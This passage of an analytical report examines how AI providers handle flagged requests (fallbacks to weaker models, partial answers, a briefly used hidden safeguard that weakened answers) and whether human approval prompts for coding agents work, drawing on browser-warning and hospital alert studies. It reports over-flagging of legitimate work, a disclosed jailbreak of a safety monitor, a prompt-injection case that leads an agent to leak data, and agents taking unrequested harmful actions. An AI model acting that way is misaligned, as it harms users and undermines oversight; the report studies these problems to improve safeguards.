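None of these figures is the share of queries flagged or the false positive rate. The last three are relative reductions, so they don't show how often Fable 5.2 falls back now.

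The November figure combines a fall of about 60% for cybersecurity with one of about 40% for biology. If those two areas made up nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates for routine cybersecurity tasks.

### What the user loses in a fallback

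A fallback to a weaker model deprives both harmless users and attackers of the stronger model's extra capability. In the Amazon case, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and two rival models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. Sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would therefore have made little difference to a developer or an attacker. A fallback protects most when the stronger model can do something dangerous that the weaker one can't, which is also when a legitimate expert loses most.

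Anthropic's launch tests don't measure how much protection the fallback provides. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, but for those tests Anthropic set the system to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. In the ordinary product, an attacker could also have used any help Opus 4.8 gave.

Product settings also affect how much a false alarm disrupts the user's work. In Claude's apps, a conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. A mistaken flag on the third of 30 messages can therefore put the other 27 on the weaker model as well. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The checks also cover files, search results and everything else the model reads, so text that the user didn't write can cause a fallback. If the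 weaker model's own safeguards also flag the request, the user gets a refusal. API developers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

Some users may prefer a pause to a weaker model, and they can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message before trying again. For someone who has left an agent to do a long coding job, a pause could be less of a setback than discovering hours later that the weaker model did most of the work.

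At launch, Anthropic sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, but it now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A weaker model's reasoning may still be worth copying, so a fallback would give the requester part of what they wanted.

### Partial answers

With a partial answer, the stronger model still responds but leaves out the dangerous detail. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this in August 2025, using a method called safe-completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. Intent is a poor guide for dual-use questions, because harmless and malicious users may ask them in the same words.

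Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. A model trained this way might explain how a poison affects the body without describing how to make it.

The researchers compared GPT-5 with an earlier OpenAI model, o3, and ran a controlled experiment on the two training methods. In both comparisons, safe-completions made answers safer, especially for dual-use questions, and more helpful. The remaining failures were also less severe. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the controlled experiment makes it less likely that GPT-5's greater general ability explains the result.

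Users also seem to mind partial answers much less than refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motivation made almost no difference. However, the researchers measured how people felt about the responses, not whether the responses let them finish their work.

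Zheng and colleagues also found that nine leading models rarely gave partial answers unprompted. Six reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued partial answers. Developers who want them may therefore need to train models to give them, as OpenAI did.

The study didn't test fallbacks, so it only indirectly supports Anthropic's view that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience" than a refusal. The better response probably depends on the question. A partial answer is enough for someone who wants an explanation, while a programmer who needs working code would usually prefer a complete answer from a slightly weaker model. Partial responses suit actions less well, since a half-finished database conversion can be worse than not starting one.

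### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened some answers without notifying the user. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or about three requests in 10,000 if traffic means requests.

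*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons for using an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

Some of the objections Goldman reported were about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Others were about the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that the policy would hold back the use of AI against diseases such as cancer.

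Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within about two days of the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API developers would receive a reason. The change addressed Lambert's objection but not Howard's or Neyshabur's. Willison welcomed it but wanted Anthropic to drop the category.

A false alarm does much more harm when the user isn't told that the answer was weakened. A researcher who unknowingly receives weakened training code may spend a week testing it and wrongly conclude that a sound idea doesn't work. They have no reason to reword the request, appeal or try another model. Users whose answers were never weakened also have to wonder whether a poor result is an ordinary mistake or deliberate.

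Hiding the response probably slows attackers down, but a skilled one can still run the code or compare the answer with another model's. Visible safeguards vary widely in how well they withstand probing. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, with its monitor blocking risky content. In about ten hours, the institute developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. The jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of the test requests when allowed up to 200 attempts each. A public bounty programme for Fable 5 ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, although the institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Neither test included a hidden safeguard for comparison.

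An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. Any increase seems to have been manageable for frontier model development. By September, Anthropic listed that category among those with its lowest false positive rates, along with biology and distillation.

Anthropic now also charges for requests that the classifiers in those three categories stop before the model has produced any output. This makes probing more expensive and is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but harmless users pay the charge too. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a flagged request with 100,000 tokens of context would cost about a dollar before any discounts. A user who can see this cost can dispute it or avoid it, which makes visible fallback a better default than secretly weakened answers.

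### OpenAI's rerouting and trusted access

In February 2026, four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5, OpenAI began rerouting some flagged cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether the content is low-risk, high-risk but possibly legitimate, or harmful.

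OpenAI tested the second stage on difficult examples that experts had labelled. The results show how many false alarms it was willing to accept:

| Content checked | Risky items flagged | Flags that were correct |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four flags on responses were mistaken. The test deliberately included borderline cases and past failures, so these figures don't show how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic.

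A mistaken flag can affect the user beyond one weaker answer, because it also counts towards the account-level restrictions described earlier. According to the system card, false alarms also give OpenAI more to review and can delay the detection of real attackers.

Trusted access is meant to make false alarms less disruptive for professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a developer fixing a program or an attacker planning to break into it. Logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex had access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities by default. Those who frequently used the riskier abilities had to verify their identity to keep that access.

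Anthropic, by contrast, restricts everyone on Fable by default, and organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. OpenAI's approach spares the occasional legitimate user, but it may give an attacker some time with the stronger model before enough flags accumulate. Anthropic's approach prevents this but causes more false alarms for people who haven't applied.

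Vetting can also make flags on the remaining users more informative. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 800 come from legitimate professionals. If all those professionals move to a trusted programme, the harmful share of flags rises from 1% to 5%. This assumes no attacker gets through the vetting, and OpenAI acknowledges that some might.

Verification doesn't help a programmer whose project happens to contain the word "hook", since they may have no security work to verify. The cybersecurity programme also doesn't cover every model; Opus 5.5 isn't available through it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Another option is to offer the capability inside a narrower product. Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers outside the programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code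 for vulnerabilities.

### Does a cheap fallback lead to more flags?

The earlier worked example assigned a loss of 5 to a mistaken refusal and 1 to a mistaken fallback. With those values, a monitor that could only allow or refuse would refuse requests with more than about a 4.8% chance of harm, while one that could only allow or fall back would use the fallback above about 1%. An operator is therefore right to flag more requests when the loss from a mistaken fallback is small.

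Harmless users still lose more overall than under refusals if the lower threshold produces more than five times as many false alarms, even though the loss from each one is smaller. The extra protection may justify that, but only if the operator has estimated the loss per false alarm correctly. If a mistaken fallback really causes users a loss of 3, the threshold should be about 3.1%. An operator who assumes a loss of 1 will wrongly send requests between 1% and 3.1% to the weaker model.

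Fable 5's launch fits this pattern. Anthropic could hardly have released a general-purpose model that refused nearly every biology question, but it could release one that passed those questions to Opus 4.8. It has since given Opus 5 a fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5.5 one for biology as well. However, these models were also all more capable than Opus 4.8, which was a separate reason for stricter safeguards.

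Flags haven't risen steadily as fallbacks have spread. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cybersecurity fallbacks are less common on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model checks anything the probe flags.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid excessive flagging. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, despite 55% fewer blocks. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added no measurable protection. The fallback had made it practical to launch with an imprecise classifier, and users dealt with its false alarms while Anthropic improved it.

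When a false alarm switches a user to a weaker model, the operator can estimate the harm from what the user does next. Someone who switches straight back to the stronger model, or turns off automatic switching, probably found the weaker model's answer inadequate.

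## Whether people keep reading approval prompts and warnings

An ask level works only if the person answering can tell a harmful action from a harmless one and looks closely enough to do so. In the earlier worked example, asking was clearly worthwhile with a reviewer who caught 90% of harmful actions and nearly useless with one who caught 13.6%, a figure from a study Anthropic published in August 2026.

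### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

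The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same set (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed.

We can also use these counts to roughly estimate how much a person would add to a good classifier. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Asking a person about everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the worked example, asking a person was never worthwhile if their catch rate was below 10.5%. People might do better on cases where a classifier is uncertain, but Anthropic didn't publish separate figures for those.

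Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it can't explain most of the misses, since testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on.

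The study's biggest weakness is that the testers had nothing to lose, since they worked on code that wasn't theirs in an environment built for the study. Research on browser warnings suggests that this could matter a lot. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes two laboratory studies in which 55% to 80% of participants clicked past a Firefox security warning. In ordinary use, people clicked past a similar warning 33% of the time. If Anthropic's setting inflated the miss rate by the same proportion, developers working on their own code would catch roughly half to two-thirds of dangerous commands. With this crude correction, people would still do much worse than auto mode, but asking them would be worthwhile in the worked example.

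Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its classifier may be especially good at spotting the kinds of command Anthropic considers dangerous. Willison, an outside commentator, agreed that people stop reading constant prompts. He also pointed out that auto mode would have let 11% of the commands through, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

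### Approvals and harm in real sessions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. That rate is weak evidence about whether they read the prompts, because nearly all the prompts concern harmless actions. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Plans are a more informative comparison. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Many of those users probably just want a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch problems. But it does show that users will read a proposal and object to it when the question is about how to do their work.

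Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade them for severity and user authorisation. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database.

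This avoids the artificial setting but has a selection problem. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't say how often the pipeline flagged each kind. Suppose it flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Users also chose their own mode, and people working on fragile production systems may have preferred to approve each action themselves. The result is consistent with the tester study but adds only modest support.

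### How users get rid of prompts

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had similarly broad rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

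OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Besides the broad `python` rules described earlier, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of the agent with its safeguards off. Other users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions.

For *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) screened 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Thirteen said they used the permanent "Always Allow" permission just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

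An ask level can therefore turn into an allow level without the operator changing anything. Tests of prompts include only people who still see the prompts, so they overstate the real catch rate of a monitor that asks.

Li and colleagues built ConLeash to make permanent permissions safer. It offers to allow an action for one file, one folder or a wider area, and asks again only when the agent leaves that area. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% with an ordinary tool-wide "Always Allow", and ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls based on earlier answers. The experiment shows that people will accept narrower permissions when offered them, but not that they refuse harmful requests more often at the next prompt.

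### Browser warnings

Browser makers have faced this problem for much longer. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in 2013. The warnings covered malicious software, phishing (sites that impersonate others to steal information) and SSL errors, which occur when the browser can't verify that a connection is secure. Users could override all of these warnings.

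| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost never false alarms. SSL warnings often came from badly configured but harmless websites, and people ignored them much more. A coding agent's approval prompts are even less likely to indicate a real problem, since they appear for routine actions and usually give no sign that anything is wrong.

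Repetition may explain part of the gap between the two browsers. Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome showed the same SSL warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspect site but visits another nine times. For the same behaviour, Firefox would record one override in two warnings and Chrome nine in ten. Chrome's users also saw more warnings, which may have made them pay less attention to each. Another part of the gap comes from Chrome not letting users override SSL errors on certain important sites, so the warnings they could override were more often for less important sites.

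Technical skill didn't reliably help. Users of Chrome's nightly test version, who are probably more expert than most, continued past 54.8% of malware warnings. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, but it is a reason not to assume developers will be more careful than other people.

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated stimulus. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans to study it and found that visual processing of a security warning dropped sharply by the second viewing. In a later experiment, attention fell over a working week but partly recovered between days. An agent that asks dozens of questions in an afternoon leaves no time for that recovery. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

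Design can change what people do even when it doesn't improve their understanding. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a redesign of Chrome's SSL warning that used plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". After Chrome adopted the design, users heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%, but comprehension remained low in surveys with 7,537 responses. According to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*, users in the experiment heeded the successful design 58.3% of the time and another new version only 32.1%.

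Felt and colleagues attribute the improvement to visual design that steers users towards the safe choice. The same approach would make an agent's users refuse more harmful actions, but presumably more harmless ones too. A prompt that makes refusal the easy choice is similar to the overridable blocks in Codex and Claude Code.

### Prompts that explain the consequences

Some people conclude from this that asking users for approval doesn't work as a response level. Others think the problem is that current agents send too many prompts that explain too little. Two experiments from 2026 help distinguish between these views.

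*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests prompts that give the reviewer more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

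Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six harmless requests, using one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
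| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface quoted the user's instruction and briefly stated where the file's contents came from and where the file would go. Most of the improvement came from supplying these facts. It is uncertain whether organising them helped further, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points with a 95% interval that included zero. Organising them also made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary.

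In the worked example, replacing the short description with the best prompt would raise the largest saving per question from about 1.5 minutes to 2.4, even after counting the extra reading time and the harmless requests that people wrongly refused. These catch rates are probably higher than they would be in real work, because half of the requests were harmful and the volunteers had nothing to do but judge them.

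A prompt this detailed also takes so long to read that it is practical only if it appears rarely. In the snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, manual approval would have required 720 questions for 10,000 actions. At 33 seconds each, answering them would take more than six and a half hours.

An operator who can build an informative prompt may already have a classifier good enough to decide without asking a person. The facts in the best prompt come from an automatic monitor that tracks where each file's contents originated. In a separate test, that monitor detected 89.2% of violations by itself, while the volunteers caught 75.8% of harmful requests with facts that the researchers had supplied. The two tests used different cases, so they don't prove that the monitor is better than a person. When Hossain and colleagues used the monitor to block actions automatically, harmful effects fell from 43.3%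 to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss in harmless work.

### Fewer prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people judge better when they see fewer questions. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

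One group approved or denied all 18 actions, seven of which should have been stopped, and blocked 59.6% of those seven. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, which included all seven that should have been stopped. This is close to an ideal ask level, since "no" was the right answer to seven of the ten questions, but the group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

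Cutting the number of prompts almost in half therefore brought no visible benefit. But 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about the difference between five prompts a day and 50. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless enough that people may have been happy to accept them. For example, more than 80% of participants in both groups let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the groups blocked about 68% and 60% of the rest.

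Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary words, including any amount or recipient, whereas the testers had to recognise a dangerous command. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with the evidence that clearer prompts help.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. In 24 of 56 cases, participants approved an action that they had said beforehand the agent should never take. Yan warns that "ask" can look like a cautious compromise when it only postpones the decision. Participants in all three groups nevertheless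 reported feeling highly in control.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the trade-off as an inverted U, where asking a reviewer who is getting tired more questions improves oversight up to a point and then worsens it. The curve comes from a simulation and nobody has yet fitted it to real reviewers of agent actions, so an operator can't use it to choose the right number of prompts.

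### When developers pay attention

Developers' own accounts suggest that they read some permission requests more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

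If people do slow down when asked to approve a deletion, a monitor could get better answers by asking only about such actions. The tester study gives reason to doubt that they do, because the testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands. Either the testers cared less about their machines than developers do, or developers overestimate how carefully they read.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found more signs of the second problem in a survey of 203 developers. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used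 agents. Training reviewers about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough alone to make an ask level work.

Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the same developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Asking about ambiguous instructions is more like seeking plan approval than showing a permission prompt, because the agent needs information that only the user has. The evidence for asking is also strongest in this case, given how often users reject plans.

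The case against the current design of permission prompts is strong, but the case against asking for approval at all is weaker. Better information substantially reduced bad approvals, but none of these experiments tested rare, well-explained prompts over weeks of real work with something at stake. An operator who wants to rely on such prompts could test its own reviewers with Anthropic's method, occasionally showing them a dangerous command that can't run. Around 50 such tests would distinguish a team that catches 14% of the dangerous commands from one that catches half, although reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully.

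## What hospitals learned from tiered alerts and hard stops

Hospitals have been asking people to respond to computer warnings for decades, in real work and with patients' health at stake. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and raises an alert if a rule matches. Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed the research on the strictest alerts in 2018. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes their estimate that 6% to 8% of orders trigger an alert, and their definitions of three kinds:

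- **Passive alert:** information appears on the screen, and the doctor can carry on without responding.
- **Soft stop:** the doctor can go ahead only after acknowledging the alert and entering a reason.
- **Hard stop:** the doctor can't go ahead at all, or can do so only if a third party overrides the stop.

A passive alert corresponds to a monitor's warning, and a hard stop corresponds to a hard block. A soft stop pauses the action, as an ask does, but the doctor who answers it is defending a decision they have just made. A Claude Code user at an approval prompt is judging the agent's decision, which is more like a pharmacist checking a doctor's order.

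### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found an override rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported an average of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Because the rates vary so much, neither average is a good guide to the rate at any particular hospital.

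Doctors can be right to override an alert. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already managing the risk or the alert wasn't relevant. The same article cites earlier research in which doctors were right to override up to 84% of alerts.

O'Sullivan and colleagues, however, found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. According to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government health research agency AHRQ, whether an override is appropriate depends largely on the type of alert. A 90% override rate could therefore come from doctors who ignore serious warnings or from software that raises too many pointless ones.

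One of the most common reasons doctors enter when they override an alert is "Will monitor", which O'Sullivan and colleagues say gives little insight into alert fatigue. If an AI monitor let users override a block by typing a reason, an auditor would have the same trouble interpreting those reasons.

### One hospital with tiers and one without

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two US teaching hospitals that used the same drug interaction database. One sorted its alerts into three tiers by severity, with hard stops for the most severe, while the other showed every alert as the same kind of interruption. The researchers analysed 71,350 alerts from one year.

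| Alerts | Accepted at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the untiered hospital |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The most severe alerts at the tiered hospital had a 100% acceptance rate because doctors couldn't override them. Every one counted as accepted, whether or not the doctor read it or agreed with it. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a presentation of the study, labels the two figures "hard stop" and "not a hard stop". The 100% rate doesn't measure how many of the blocked orders were mistakes.

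The middle row is better evidence for tiering, because doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts. Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as many of them. The slide suggests they had less alert fatigue because the software interrupted them less often. If so, the hospital gained most from making its minor alerts less intrusive. The hard stops probably contributed little to the overall rate, which was the same as the rate for moderately severe alerts.

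However, nobody assigned doctors to the two hospitals at random. The hospitals had different staff and ordering systems, and Paterno and colleagues didn't compare acceptance before and after tiering. If one hospital's doctors were already more receptive to alerts, that could have produced the same pattern.

AHRQ's *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007) confirms that the untiered hospital presented every alert at the same level. Its doctors overrode two-thirds of the most severe alerts, but the 34% they accepted was over three times the rate for moderate ones, which suggests that they read at least some of the alerts.

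### Reminder, warning and mandatory revision in Shanghai

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for all three levels at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. It analyses 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged there during 2024.

| Level | What the physician had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Not issued |
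| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise, or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The reminders had almost no effect. The rate for the mandatory level is high for the same reason as Paterno's 100%, but that level covered few prescriptions. Warnings accounted for 91% of all the prescriptions the system stopped, which is the best evidence so far that a middle level can produce most of a tiered system's effect.

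Part of the gap between reminders and warnings comes from what the hospital assigned to each level. Most dose alerts were warnings, while the hospital had downgraded to reminders any alerts about whether a drug suited the patient's condition. Physicians may be more willing to correct a dose than to change their minds about a treatment.

One nasal spray also had a large effect on the results. Children aged 3 to 11 should get one spray per nostril, but the ordering system filled in the adult dose of two. The checking software treated the "2" as the total for both nostrils, which would have been correct for a child, and let the orders through. In April 2024, pharmacists noticed the mismatch and changed the rule. The software had been flagging this error two to four times a month, and in May it flagged it 3,022 times.

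Over the year, the spray produced 17,729 flags, and 85% of the flagged prescriptions were not issued. If all of those flags were warnings, the success rate for the remaining warnings was about 43%. Physicians had little reason to insist on a dose that the computer had filled in. An alert that people can override probably works best when it points out something they didn't know and wouldn't have chosen, as it did here.

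By contrast, 97% of the 25,844 flagged prescriptions with a documented reason were issued. A pharmacist who was online could review the reason, but the system treated it as approved if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. Only 1,384 prescriptions went to pharmacist review in the year, and about a fifth of those reviews timed out. If a pharmacist objected, the physician could still go ahead by giving another reason. Physicians rejected the objection in 60 of 220 cases. This ask level fails open, whereas Claude Code denies an action when its classifier's server returns no verdict.

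Tang and colleagues had no independent judgement of which flagged prescriptions were mistakes, and didn't measure whether patients did better. Their figures show how much each alert level changed what physicians did.

### The hard stop that worked too well

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard stop in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. It applied only to the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this one of very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so the case for blocking the combination was about as strong as it could be.

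The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In one, a near-hard stop blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The other group kept the existing system, in which a pharmacist warned the clinician. Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes of the alert, to 57.2% of the near-hard stops and 13.5% of the alerts in the other group.

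The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so certain to work that leaving any patients without it would be unethical. The board ended the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

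In the near-hard stop group, 111 of 194 alerts got the desired response. At the other group's rate, about 26 would have done so. The block therefore prevented about 85 more orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or one delay for every 21 extra orders prevented. If a delay were as bad as a serious bleed, the block would have been worthwhile only if more than about one in 21 of those orders would have caused a serious bleed. A delay that harms nobody is much less serious than that, so the real break-even point is probably lower. But a longer trial might have included a delay that did cause harm.

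The trial doesn't isolate the effect of making an alert harder to override, because the comparison was with a pharmacist's warning, not an ordinary soft stop. The ten-minute measure may also have missed some prescriptions that changed after a later call from the pharmacist. Even with these limitations, the gap of 44 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who have HIV. After the trial, the hospitals replaced the block with calls from pharmacists. A block with a quicker route for urgent cases might have kept most of the benefit without the delays, but the researchers didn't test one.

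### What other hard stops did

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. Of the 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care, 11 found an improvement. Half of the studies that measured patients' health also found one. The improvements included fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

Only four of these studies compared a hard stop with a soft one, which is the comparison that matters for choosing levels. Three favoured the hard stop, including one that found hard stops saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds of stop improved on having no alert by about the same amount. No study compared how often patients came to harm under hard and soft stops.

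Hard stops also led some clinicians to work around the software. Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found poor acceptance. In one, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a clinical note template, so some stopped using the template. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the alert threshold. In the third, many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when that produced contradictory records. A hospital that checked only whether staff completed the assessment would have counted this as a success.

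Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops had usually involved those staff in the design and responded quickly to complaints. One study suggested that its hard stops were well accepted because they were rare.

### Does showing fewer alerts help patients?

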